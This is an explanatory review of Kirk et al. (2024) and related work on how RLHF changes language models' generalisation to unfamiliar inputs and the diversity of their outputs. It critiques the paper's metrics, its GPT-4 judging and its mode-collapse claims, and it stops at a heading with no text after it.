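# Kirk et al. (2024) on RLHF, generalisation and output diversity

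## What did the paper test, and how were its models trained?

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, tested how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method used for chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, affects a large language model's (LLM's) performance on inputs unlike its training data and the variety of its outputs. They concluded that RLHF models generalise better to unfamiliar inputs than models trained only to imitate example answers, by a margin that depends on the measure, but produce much less varied text. The seven authors, at University College London, Meta and the University of Oxford, released the paper in October 2023 and published it in 2024 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference.

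Chatbot users often type things unlike anything in the training data, so developers have good reason to care about out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than that data. Variety matters for narrower purposes, such as giving a user twenty different story openings. Kirk and colleagues also mention red-teaming, in which people or models generate many test inputs to find a model's failures.

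### From base model to RLHF

Training starts from a base model, a network trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Kirk and colleagues mostly used LLaMA 7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. It can continue a Reddit post fluently, but it has not been trained to summarise one on request.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the task by example. The model trains on inputs paired with good outputs, and each update raises the probability of the example's tokens. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the OpenAI work whose recipe Kirk and colleagues followed, pointed out two weaknesses. The training objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a slightly different choice of synonym, and it pushes the model to imitate the poor examples along with the good ones.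 (Having to cover every example is presumably also part of why SFT models stay varied.)

The next stage turns human judgement into a number. People read an input with two candidate outputs and pick the better one. A reward model, here another copy of the base network with an added layer that outputs a single score, then trains to predict their choices. If it gives outputs A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

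1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

An output with a one-point lead has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one with a three-point lead has a 95% chance. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the choice people made.

Last comes reinforcement learning. A copy of the SFT model writes an output, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the network in small steps so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Nobody supplies a correct answer at this stage. For an input x and an output y, the quantity that PPO maximises is

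R(x, y) = RM(x, y) − β · KL(RL policy ‖ SFT policy).

"Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the next action, in this case the language model choosing the next token. RM(x, y) is the reward model's score. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's output distribution has moved from the SFT model's. It is the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability for an output to the SFT model's, averaged over outputs that the new model generates. It is zero when the models agree. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for moving away, and Kirk and colleagues used 0.05. An output that has become 100 times more likely than it was under the SFT model has a log ratio of about 4.6, so the penalty lowers its reward by 0.23 points.

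Stiennon and colleagues used this KL penalty to keep the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model trained, and to stop the model from "collapsing to a single mode", or putting nearly all its probability on one sort of output. However, raising β did not restore variety when Kirk and colleagues tried it.

Kirk and colleagues departed from the OpenAI recipe in a few ways, mostly to save computation. The largest change was freezing the first 80% of each network's layers, so training altered only the rest. They measured the loss in performance on three small models. At 1.3 billion parameters, freezing lowered ROUGE-1, a standard measure of word overlap with human summaries, from 0.235 to 0.221, which they judged acceptable. This check did not measure diversity. They also tried several learning rates for each type of model and chose the best one using data from the same source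 as the training set, even for the out-of-distribution tests. A developer without an advance sample of the unfamiliar inputs would have to do the same.

### Why the paper includes best-of-16

RLHF uses information from a reward model and changes the SFT model's weights through PPO. To help separate the effects of the two, Kirk and colleagues also tested best-of-16 sampling, which leaves the SFT model unchanged. The model generates 16 outputs for each input, and the one the reward model scores highest becomes the answer. If these answers were as uniform as RLHF outputs, the likely cause would be the reward model's scores, whereas if they stayed varied, the likely cause would be PPO.

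Picking the best of 16 samples is an imperfect control because the KL divergence from the SFT model cannot exceed ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.8, while PPO has no such limit. A difference between the two methods might therefore come from how strongly each one optimises for reward, rather than from reinforcement learning itself. Best-of-16 also requires generating and scoring sixteen samples for every answer, so Kirk and colleagues consider RLHF more practical.

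Kirk et al. did not test direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method published earlier in 2023 that trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

### Two tasks and a spare set of models

The first task was summarising Reddit posts. Users often end a long post with a short summary labelled TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), so researchers have many posts with human summaries. Stiennon and colleagues filtered about three million posts down to 123,169, keeping forums that a general reader can follow and summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. In one example, a 20-year-old man asks for advice about his upcoming first date, a bicycle trip to the beach, and summarises his post in two short sentences. There are only so many ways to summarise a post like that, so the task probably leaves less room for variety than fiction would.

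Kirk and colleagues trained their SFT model on 116,722 of these posts. They trained the reward model on human comparisons released by Stiennon and colleagues. They report about 64,000 comparisons in the main text but list 92,858 for the training split in an appendix. PPO needed only the posts, since the model writes its own summaries, and training converged after roughly 250 steps. TL;DR has remained a common test bed. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduced the OpenAI pipeline on it with openly available models, and *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) used it to compare a new algorithm with PPO.

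For the second task, following written instructions, Kirk and colleagues used LLaMA 7B models that other researchers had already trained and released with AlpacaFarm, a 2023 framework for studying methods that learn from human feedback. The AlpacaFarm SFT model was trained on answers written by an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, whereas the summarisation model was trained on summaries written by people. The training procedures also differ. When a result holds on one task but not the other, it is therefore hard to tell whether the task or the training is responsible.

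An appendix adds a third set of models, to see whether the summarisation findings survive changes in model size and in the kind of unfamiliar input. Here the base models came from OPT, an open family from Meta, in five sizes from 125 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Kirk and colleagues divided the TL;DR data itself, in three separate ways:

- by length, training on posts under the median of 245 words and keeping the longer ones as unfamiliar inputs;
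- by sentiment, training on posts that an automatic classifier scored below the median and keeping the more positive ones;
- by forum (or "subreddit"), training on r/relationships, which supplies about 60% of the posts, and keeping everything else.

They split the human comparisons the same way, so the reward model wasn't trained on the held-out half either. For best-of-N sampling, they drew 64 outputs here instead of 16.

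There is some reason to doubt the results from the smallest OPT models. In the layer-freezing check, the reward models with frozen layers picked the human-preferred summary 48.2% of the time at 125 million parameters and 49.8% at 350 million, when chance would give 50%. PPO at those sizes was therefore optimising a signal that was more or less noise, so its effects on the outputs are some evidence about optimisation against a score, but very little about human preferences.

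### What researchers believed before

Earlier evidence on generalisation was encouraging. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model about ten times as large. Their RLHF models, trained only on Reddit, also summarised news articles nearly as well as a model fine-tuned on news. But they sampled at temperature zero in those human evaluations, which makes a model take its most likely token at every step, so the evaluations could not measure how varied a model's outputs are for a given input.

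Evidence on diversity came from experiments with automatic rewards. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, towards 17 simple targets, such as including a given word or satisfying a sentiment classifier. They compared their own method with PPO plus a KL penalty and measured diversity with self-BLEU, which is how much each output's word sequences overlap with those of the other outputs (higher means less diverse). PPO earned slightly more reward, but its outputs were less diverse. In the test that rewarded very positive text, 4,418 of 10,000 samples from the PPO model were the same sentence thanking readers for supporting journalism, and another 3,560 were a second sentence.

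Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) also used self-BLEU in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, and found that reinforcement learning with a weaker KL penalty produced less varied test questions. We can't learn much about RLHF itself from either experiment, because the rewards came from word checks and classifiers, which a model can satisfy by repeating one successful sentence. Perez and colleagues also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm.

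Kirk and colleagues set out to test a conjecture from a November 2022 blog post, *Mysteries of mode collapse* (Janus, 2022). Janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the company Conjecture, compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002 with davinci, an older base model. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 kept repeating that there is no one answer. Even when Janus edited its reply partway through and let it continue, it often returned to nearly the same ending. Raising the temperature did not produce useful variety, and at 1.9 the text became incoherent. Janus attributed this lack of variety to RLHF and called it mode collapse, after a similar failure in image-generating networks.

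Janus reported that some prompts left text-davinci-002 fairly varied and that dissimilar prompts tended to lead to different stock answers, although readers sometimes take the post to mean that RLHF narrows outputs whatever the prompt. The only model in the post that reached the same outcome from every prompt was an OpenAI model over-trained to produce positive sentiment, which turned every story into a wedding party. Janus got this anecdote from Paul Christiano, who formerly worked at OpenAI, and the prompts all came from a fiction dataset. It is still the closest match to the claim that Kirk and colleagues tested, that an RLHF model leans towards one style even when the inputs differ.

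In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, posted on 19 November 2022, Janus reported that OpenAI had not used RLHF to train text-davinci-002, the main example of the collapse attributed to RLHF. OpenAI's documentation soon confirmed that the company had instead fine-tuned the model by supervised learning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that human labellers had given the top rating. OpenAI trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with PPO. Janus still held that RLHF causes collapse too, citing the wedding-party model and an over-trained summariser from Stiennon and colleagues.

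In March 2023, Conjecture published a reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse*, after rerunning some of the prompts on both models. The supervised model strongly favoured 97, but the RLHF model did not, and the base model's answers were not consistently the most varied across four random-number prompts. Commenters disagreed with the reply. One had found text-davinci-003 far narrower than text-davinci-002 at writing poetry, and argued that randomness in the next token is the wrong thing to measure, because a model can vary its wording at every step and still end every story with a wedding.

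Outsiders could not use OpenAI's models to tell whether RLHF makes outputs less varied, because they did not know what data the models were trained on. For instance, the highly rated outputs in text-davinci-002's training data might have come from earlier RLHF models, in which case supervised learning had copied a narrowness that RLHF created. A commenter on Janus's correction suggested training models by several methods on known data, and Kirk and colleagues did this in their summarisation experiments. Their instruction-following comparison is less well controlled, because the AlpacaFarm SFT model was trained to imitate text-davinci-003, an RLHF model, and so may have inherited some of the loss of diversity they were looking for.

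## How much output diversity does RLHF remove?

On the summarisation task, RLHF removed about half of the variety among LLaMA 7B's summaries of the same post, and most of that variety for the OPT models. Summaries of different posts stayed almost as varied as before. Kirk and colleagues count both results as losses of diversity, but the loss between posts is so small that it appears only with some model sizes and measures.

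### Three measures, used in two ways

Kirk and colleagues took 500 inputs from the test set and sampled 16 outputs for each at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. They then scored sets of outputs for variety of wording, meaning and logical content.

The wording measure is expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), where an n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. An older measure, distinct-n, divides the number of different n-grams in a set of texts by the total number. This penalises long texts, because every extra word adds to the total, while only a new word adds to the number of different ones. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric*, replaced the total with the number of different tokens to expect in a random text of that length:

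EAD = u / (V · [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

Here u is the number of different tokens, C is the total number of tokens and V is the vocabulary size. If each token is drawn at random from V equally likely ones, the probability that a particular token never appears is ((V − 1)/V)^C, so the denominator is the expected number of different tokens. Kirk and colleagues averaged the score over n-grams of one to five tokens.

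Kirk et al. (2024) measured diversity of meaning with Sentence-BERT, a network that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions, and the cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when the directions are the same. Sentence-BERT diversity is one minus the average cosine similarity between the outputs in a set.

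The logical measure relies on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Stasaski and Hearst (2022), in *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference*, compared every pair of replies to a conversation in both directions, scored each contradiction +1 and each entailment −1, and added up the results. For example, "Nothing, really" and "Pretty much everything" are contradictory replies to "What did I miss?", so they raise the score. Kirk and colleagues gave the NLI classifier single sentences sampled from the outputs, because whole outputs look less like its training data. A higher score is not clearly better for summaries, because if two summaries of the same post contradict each other, at least one is probably wrong.

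Each measure D takes a set of outputs and returns a number. Kirk and colleagues applied it to two kinds of set:

Per-input diversity = [D(O₁) + D(O₂) + … + D(O₅₀₀)] / 500

Across-input diversity = D({y₁, y₂, …, y₅₀₀})

O₁ is the set of 16 outputs for the first input, and y₁ is the first output in that set.

Two models can have the same across-input diversity but very different per-input diversity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models A and B each write three outputs for one prompt. The outputs have a mean similarity of 0.5 for A and 0.95 for B, so per-input diversity, which is one minus mean similarity, is 0.5 for A and 0.05 for B. If outputs to different prompts have a mean similarity of 0.25 for both models, across-input diversity is 0.75 for both. Model B gives nearly the same answer each time it gets the same prompt, but its answers to different prompts vary as much as model A's.

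### Several summaries of one post

Kirk and colleagues show the LLaMA 7B results only as charts, so the values here are approximate. Per-input EAD was about 0.8 for the SFT model and about 0.4 for the RLHF model. Sentence-BERT diversity was between 0.4 and 0.5 for the SFT model and between 0.2 and 0.3 for the RLHF model. NLI diversity was about 0.90 for both models, with no meaningful difference.

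The OPT models lost much more diversity. The table gives the scores at each model size, averaged over the three ways of dividing the Reddit data. Each cell gives the RLHF score, then the SFT score.

| Model size | Per-input EAD | Per-input Sentence-BERT | Per-input NLI | Across-input EAD | Across-input Sentence-BERT | Across-input NLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.15 / 0.81 | 0.15 / 0.50 | −1.08 / 0.26 | 0.69 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.73 | 0.05 / 0.35 |
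| 350M | 0.15 / 0.80 | 0.12 / 0.46 | −0.96 / 0.20 | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.20 / 0.38 |
| 1.3B | 0.13 / 0.81 | 0.15 / 0.48 | −1.00 / 0.12 | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.68 / 0.73 | 0.25 / 0.36 |
| 2.7B | 0.16 / 0.80 | 0.13 / 0.45 | −1.07 / 0.09 | 0.86 / 0.87 | 0.70 / 0.74 | 0.30 / 0.28 |
| 6.7B | 0.07 / 0.79 | 0.06 / 0.45 | −1.54 / 0.06 | 0.87 / 0.87 | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.32 / 0.32 |

After RLHF, the largest OPT model, with 6.7 billion parameters, had a per-input EAD of 0.07, which is about as low as the measure goes. Sixteen identical copies of a 35-token summary with no repeated words would score roughly 0.06, so the model must have been writing nearly the same summary of a post every time, even at temperature 1. LLaMA 7B, which is nearly the same size and was trained with much the same recipe, kept about half of its variety. How much diversity RLHF removes therefore depends heavily on the base model,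 and a single figure would be misleading.

The two smallest OPT models also became very repetitive, even though their reward models did no better than chance. PPO can apparently narrow a model's outputs this much without an accurate reward model.

The NLI diversity scores for LLaMA and OPT must be on different scales, because the LLaMA charts show values around 0.9 while the OPT tables range from −1.54 to 0.38. Neither set uses the plain sum that Stasaski and Hearst defined, which would be a whole number for any one set of outputs. The OPT scores can't be averages over pairs either, since those could not fall below −1. RLHF can therefore be compared with SFT within one model family, but LLaMA's 0.90 can't be compared with OPT's 0.06. RLHF lowered per-input NLI diversity in OPT models of every size, so the finding that RLHF does not change logical diversity holds only for LLaMA.

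### Does RLHF push different posts towards one style?

Across inputs, the LLaMA RLHF model scored at most a few hundredths below the SFT model on EAD and Sentence-BERT diversity, and about the same on NLI diversity. Kirk and colleagues took this as evidence for the mode collapse that Janus had described, in which a model leans towards one style whatever the input. They believed it was the "first rigorous empirical demonstration of across-input mode collapse" from RLHF specifically.

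A difference of a few hundredths is weak evidence for such a strong claim. Kirk et al. show the spread of the per-input scores over the 500 inputs, but they give no margin of error for an across-input score, which is a single number calculated from one set of outputs.

The OPT results support the claim at only some model sizes and weaken it at others. RLHF lowered across-input Sentence-BERT diversity by 0.05 at 1.3 billion parameters and by 0.04 at 2.7 billion, with almost no change in EAD. At 6.7 billion, the scores are equal on all three measures, which does not fit the appendix's statement that RLHF models are "consistently less diverse" on Sentence-BERT. The 6.7-billion model also produces the most repetitive summaries of any single post. It behaves like model B in the invented example, which gives one summary per post and a different one for each post. The clearest drop is at 125 million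 parameters, where EAD fell from 0.86 to 0.69 and Sentence-BERT diversity from 0.73 to 0.63, but that model was optimising a nearly meaningless reward.

Even a real drop in across-input diversity may not come from a shared style. An SFT model's summaries of one post vary around a typical summary of that post, and this variation accounts for some of the distance between summaries of different posts. RLHF can therefore shrink that distance just by removing this variation.

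Equal scores don't rule out a shared style, either. Summaries of a break-up and a tax problem will have quite different embeddings even if both have the same tone and sentence structure. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had people rate 90 pairs of chatbot responses separately for similarity of meaning and of form. A modern embedding model's similarity scores correlated at only 0.14 with the ratings of form (not statistically significant). EAD would catch a stock phrase that recurs in many summaries, but not a habit of tone or structure that uses different words each time. Across-input mode collapse in summarisation is therefore still possible, but Kirk and colleagues' evidence for it is weak, while their evidence for per-input collapse is much stronger.

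### What best-of-16 shows about the reward model

Best-of-16 uses the same reward model as RLHF but without PPO, and for LLaMA it matched or exceeded the SFT model's across-input diversity on EAD and Sentence-BERT. Kirk and colleagues concluded that using a reward model cannot by itself explain the RLHF model's drop in diversity.

The conclusion is reasonable for a small amount of optimisation, but PPO's KL divergence from the SFT model reached roughly 15 during training, whereas best-of-16's can't exceed about 1.8. A reward model preference that has little effect at a divergence of 1.8 might have a large effect at 15.

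The OPT results also suggest the opposite. Picking the best of 64 samples gave across-input Sentence-BERT scores of 0.71 or 0.72 at every size, slightly below SFT's 0.73 or 0.74. At 2.7 billion parameters, this drop accounts for 0.03 of the 0.04 that RLHF lost. At 6.7 billion, best-of-64 scored 0.71 and the RLHF model 0.73, so selection by the reward model reduced variety while PPO did not. These differences are as small as the ones behind the mode collapse claim, so they deserve as much caution.

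The main per-input results cover only SFT and RLHF. Unfortunately, they omit best-of-16, which would have been most useful as a control here because the large drop in diversity is per-input. Measuring it would have required generating 256 samples per post to get 16 selected summaries.

### Instruction following, and the problem of length

All of these results come from summarising Reddit posts. Kirk and colleagues also ran initial tests on the instruction-following models and saw no meaningful differences in diversity, though they report no scores. They think the measures may be at fault, because they suit short outputs such as a single sentence, and answers to instructions are usually much longer. They add that RLHF models tend to write longer outputs than other models, and that most of the measures change with length.

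Qiu and colleagues offer some support for the first explanation. In one of their pairs, the two responses differed in content, length and layout, and people rated their overall similarity 2 out of 5, yet the embedding similarity was 0.852. Long answers to the same question share a topic, and an embedding of the whole answer mostly reflects the topic, so similarity scores could easily miss a loss of variety in the details.

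Length is a less convincing reason for finding no difference. EAD barely corrects for length in small sets of text. With a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens, the size Liu and colleagues used, 16 summaries of 35 tokens contain 560 tokens, and the expected number of different tokens under the formula is 555. The correction therefore changes the score by about 1%, and longer outputs will still tend to score lower because common words recur. If RLHF models write longer answers, this should make them look less varied than they are, which would create a gap rather than hide one. Another possible reason is that the SFT model, which learned from text-davinci-003, may already have had little variety for RLHF to remove.

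Length matters less for the summarisation results. No plausible difference in the length of summaries could take EAD from 0.79 to 0.07.

### How well do the measures match human judgement?

Kirk and colleagues did not ask people to judge the diversity of any model's outputs. They relied on earlier validation, writing that *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) had shown all three measures to align well with human evaluations. This overstates the case, because the 2020 study tested Sentence-BERT and the older distinct-n but could not have tested EAD or NLI diversity, which both date from 2022.

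Tevet and Berant had crowd workers write five responses to a prompt, making the content as different as possible, then choose one response and rephrase it five times. A good measure of content diversity should score the first set higher. The tasks were story endings, replies to Reddit comments and completions of three-word prompts. On these tasks, distinct-n had correlations of 0.57, 0.34 and 0.33 with the type of set, and Sentence-BERT had 0.77, 0.59 and 0.68. Other people's ratings of the sets, from 1 to 5, had correlations of 0.85, 0.63 and 0.78. Sentence-BERT was the best automatic measure overall, though somewhat worse than human raters, while distinct-n, which counts n-grams, measured content diversity poorly.

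EAD shares that weakness, because it changes only the denominator. Liu and colleagues tested it on ten dialogue generation methods. Its correlation with human ratings of diversity was 0.70 on one dataset and 0.60 on another, compared with 0.67 and 0.56 for the original measure. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) found that on newer models, diversity of wording, measured by EAD, held steady or rose while diversity of meaning, measured by Sentence-BERT, fell.

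Stasaski and Hearst tested NLI diversity on Tevet and Berant's dialogue data. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.63 for human-written replies and 0.48 for replies from a model. On the human-written set, entailments correlated more strongly with the ratings (−0.65) than contradictions did (0.46). This validation covers only several replies to one conversation. *Measuring and Improving Semantic Diversity of Dialogue Generation* (2022) pointed out that a model can vary its replies to each input and still produce monotonous replies across a whole test set. The across-input NLI scores have no comparable validation.

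None of these comparisons with human ratings used summaries, but Kirk and colleagues report diversity scores only for summarisation. Tevet and Berant left that task out because variety is not necessarily desirable in summaries.

Embeddings have done less well in later work on longer texts. Qiu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.417 between embedding similarity and human ratings of shared meaning, which rose to 0.606 when they used the same embedding model to match responses sentence by sentence. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), people rated sets of five stories from models trained in three ways, and cosine distance agreed with their ratings less well than a diversity score designed for the study. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi found that EAD and Sentence-BERT diversity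 had weak or negative correlations with ratings of a story's creativity. This result is less relevant here because they scored the variety within single stories.

These rough measures can distinguish 0.79 from 0.07, but they are not much help with a difference of 0.02. They also ignore quality. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) argues that a reliable measure should not give a high score to scrambled or nonsensical sentences, but EAD can give them one. People have the opposite bias. Tevet and Berant's pilot raters gave low diversity ratings to varied sets of poor text. An SFT model sampled at temperature 1 presumably writes some bad summaries, and Kirk and colleagues scored them along with the good ones, so some of the variety that RLHF removed may have come from bad summaries that readers would not miss.

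## Does RLHF generalise better than supervised fine-tuning?

In Kirk et al. (2024), the RLHF models scored higher than the SFT models on every set of unfamiliar inputs. Both kinds of model scored lower on these than on familiar inputs, and on two of the three unfamiliar sets their scores dropped by similar amounts. RLHF therefore generalises better in that it scores higher on new inputs, but the evidence that its scores drop less comes mostly from a single test.

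### Two meanings of "generalises better"

The scores are win rates, meaning how often GPT-4 chose the model's answer over a reference answer when given the input and both answers. The generalisation gap is the in-distribution win rate minus the out-of-distribution win rate.

In a hypothetical example, model A's win rate falls from 50% on familiar inputs to 30% on unfamiliar ones, while model B's falls from 25% to 15%. A's gap is 20 points and B's is only 10, although both lost 40% of their original win rate. A developer choosing between them should pick A, because it wins twice as often on the unfamiliar inputs. The gap matters more to someone asking whether a training method teaches skills that transfer, but a model can also have a small gap because it performs poorly on everything.

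The gap is also harder to interpret because the reference answers come from different sources. Reddit users wrote the references for the Reddit posts, while the news references were published summaries, so a lower win rate on news may partly reflect better reference summaries. Kirk and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4 compare the SFT model's answers directly with those of RLHF and best-of-16. By this measure, the method that wins more often on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones generalises better.

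### What happened on the three unfamiliar test sets

For summarisation, the unfamiliar inputs were news articles from the CNN/DailyMail dataset. Best-of-16 performed best on both Reddit posts and news, followed by RLHF and then SFT. The gap between performance on Reddit posts and on news was similar for all three.

Best-of-16's score on news depends on how well a reward model trained on Reddit summaries can judge news summaries. That reward model picked the summary people preferred in 75.8% of Reddit pairs and 71.6% of news pairs. People also agree less often about news summaries (about 66% of the time, against 70% for Reddit), so Kirk and colleagues concluded that the reward model had lost little or none of its ability to judge summaries. This would explain why best-of-16 had the same gap as SFT, since the drop would come entirely from the SFT model that writes the 16 candidates.

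Reward models do not always transfer well. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models in stages, found that RLHF often became unstable or collapsed when the prompts were unlike the reward model's training data.

For instruction following, the familiar inputs were new instructions generated in the same way as AlpacaFarm's training set. One of the two unfamiliar sets, AlpacaEval, combines instructions from several public collections. The other, Sequential Instructions, which Kirk and colleagues generated with text-davinci-003, contains requests with several linked steps, such as summarising the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing why it still matters. RLHF performed best on all three sets, followed by best-of-16 and then SFT. The generalisation gaps were about equal on AlpacaEval, but RLHF's was clearly smaller on Sequential Instructions.

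In the direct comparisons, RLHF and best-of-16 each had a win rate against SFT about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on the familiar instructions. Kirk and colleagues took this as a sign that both generalise better than SFT even on this easier set. But in their discussion they write that RLHF generalises about as well as SFT or slightly worse on less difficult shifts, and cite the direct comparisons as part of the evidence. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and 3.5 points is a small difference.

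The abstract also makes a stronger claim than the discussion. In the abstract, Kirk and colleagues write that RLHF generalises better, "particularly as the distribution shift between train and test becomes larger", but in the discussion they call the results "mixed" on measures that control for in-distribution performance. The discussion is more reliable, because the claim about larger shifts rests on comparing two test sets for the same instruction-following models. They also describe moving from Reddit to news as a difficult shift, and RLHF had no advantage in the generalisation gap there.

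The OPT experiments add little evidence. At the largest model size, best-of-64 again beat RLHF, and RLHF beat SFT, on both familiar and unfamiliar posts. But the outputs were scored by another reward model, which Kirk and colleagues trained on the full set of human comparisons. That set includes the comparisons used to train the RLHF models' own reward models, so the scoring model probably makes some of the same errors and overrates RLHF.

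### Can GPT-4's judgements support these results?

Kirk and colleagues checked GPT-4 against people in two ways. First, they used existing human comparisons, where GPT-4 agreed with people's preferences on 71.7% of the Reddit summaries and 65.5% of the news summaries, about as often as two people agree. They then took 25 inputs from each summarisation test set and had two people compare each model's summary with the reference, for 200 labels.

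| | Reddit, RLHF | Reddit, SFT | News, RLHF | News, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate from GPT-4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Win rate from people | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Agreement between people and GPT-4 | 69% | 72% | 74% | 72% |

On news articles, GPT-4 preferred the RLHF summary to the reference three times as often as it preferred the SFT summary, but people rated the two models equally. RLHF has a smaller generalisation gap than SFT by GPT-4's judgements (0.16 against 0.32), but a larger one by the human labels (0.18 against 0.10).

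The sample is too small to show which is right. GPT-4's figures of 0.24 and 0.08 represent six and two summaries out of 25. Even if all 50 human labels per model were independent, the margin of error on the difference between the models would be about 18 points. People might prefer RLHF's news summaries by the 16 points that GPT-4 found, or prefer SFT's by as much.

Kirk and colleagues describe the 72% agreement between GPT-4 and the raters as good, but that figure means little when both usually prefer the reference. If raters chose SFT's news summaries over the reference 30% of the time and a judge chose them at random 8% of the time, the two would still agree in about 67% of cases.

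Length may also distort the win rates, because AI judges often rate longer answers higher and RLHF models tend to produce them. For summaries, Kirk and colleagues told GPT-4 that a good summary is concise, which may offset this bias. For instruction following, they relied on AlpacaEval's earlier validation, ran no human check of their own and did not adjust for length. A constant bias towards long answers would raise RLHF's win rate on every test set and might leave the gap much the same. But the bias could be stronger on Sequential Instructions, the only test where RLHF had a clearly smaller gap, because longer answers there are more likely to look complete.

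### The same shift with newer models

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (January 2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested the same shift from Reddit to CNN/DailyMail with Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They used GPT-5-nano as the judge and measured per-input diversity using Kirk and colleagues' procedure.

Besides PPO, they tested group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that samples several outputs for each prompt and compares their rewards. The advantage of output i, which sets how strongly training pushes its probability up or down, is

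Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

GRPO gives an output an advantage of 1 if its reward is one standard deviation above its group's average. It doesn't need the extra network that PPO trains to estimate expected reward.

The table shows percentage win rates for models trained only on Reddit data. The last column shows Sentence-BERT diversity for Llama, measured on news articles.

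| Training | Llama, Reddit | Llama, news | Llama, gap | OLMo, Reddit | OLMo, news | OLMo, gap | Llama diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 | 43.09 | 39.04 | 4.05 | 0.46 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | −15.39 | 48.21 | 41.70 | 6.51 | 0.21 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 | 51.10 | 42.80 | 8.30 | 0.35 |
| SFT, then DPO | 85.17 | 38.29 | 46.88 | 41.10 | 40.10 | 1.00 | 0.24 |
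| DPO without SFT | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 | 40.74 | 41.70 | −0.96 | not reported |

For Llama, both reinforcement learning methods raised the win rate on news by more than 22 points over SFT. This is stronger support for RLHF than anything in the original summarisation results, but the PPO result is odd because PPO lost 15 points on Reddit, the data it trained on, and ended slightly below the untrained base model's 44.97%. A negative gap that arises this way is weak evidence of robust generalisation. Karouzos and colleagues caution that PPO training is often unstable. The GRPO result is better evidence, because GRPO improved on news without getting worse on Reddit.

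DPO did extremely well on Reddit, but when applied after SFT it gained only two points on news. It did far better on news without SFT, which suggests that the Reddit summaries used in SFT were partly responsible for the small gain.

The differences are much smaller with OLMo. PPO and GRPO beat SFT on news by about three and four points, and SFT had the smaller gap. In a second task, the models were trained on answers to engineering questions and tested on cooking questions. PPO did worse than SFT on these with both Llama (58.05% against 60.08%) and OLMo (58.15% against 64.35%). RLHF's advantage on unfamiliar inputs therefore depends on the model and the task.

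Llama also improved at summarising news without reinforcement learning. When Karouzos and colleagues added news summaries to its SFT data, SFT alone reached 57.31%, close to PPO and GRPO.

The diversity results for PPO agree with the original finding. Sentence-BERT diversity fell from 0.46 to 0.21, and EAD from 0.86 to 0.63. Karouzos and colleagues write that online reinforcement learning, which trains the model on its own new outputs, preserves more diversity than methods such as DPO that use a fixed dataset. Their figures support this for GRPO but not for PPO, which had the lowest Sentence-BERT score of the six methods they compared. GRPO scored almost the same as PPO on news and kept far more diversity, so a given improvement on unfamiliar inputs does not always come with the same loss of diversity.

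The highest win rates came from imitating a larger model. Karouzos and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B summarise the news articles and trained the smaller models on its summaries. With SFT on these summaries alone, Llama-3.1-8B reached a win rate of 83.37% on news and 95.70% on Reddit posts, which were not in this training data. SFT can therefore transfer very well when its example answers are good, or at least when the judge rates them highly. In a check of 200 pairs, split between the news and cooking tasks, the judge preferred the larger model's answer to the human reference at least 96% of the time.

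Sentence-BERT diversity was low, at 0.07, even without reinforcement learning. In a DPO version of the same experiment, about 10% of the summaries followed one template: they opened with "The article discusses" and went on to what the author argues or describes. The template appeared in 10.5% of the larger model's own summaries but only about 0.2% of the human ones. Each summary reads well by itself, so a judge that sees one at a time can't detect the repetition.

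### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

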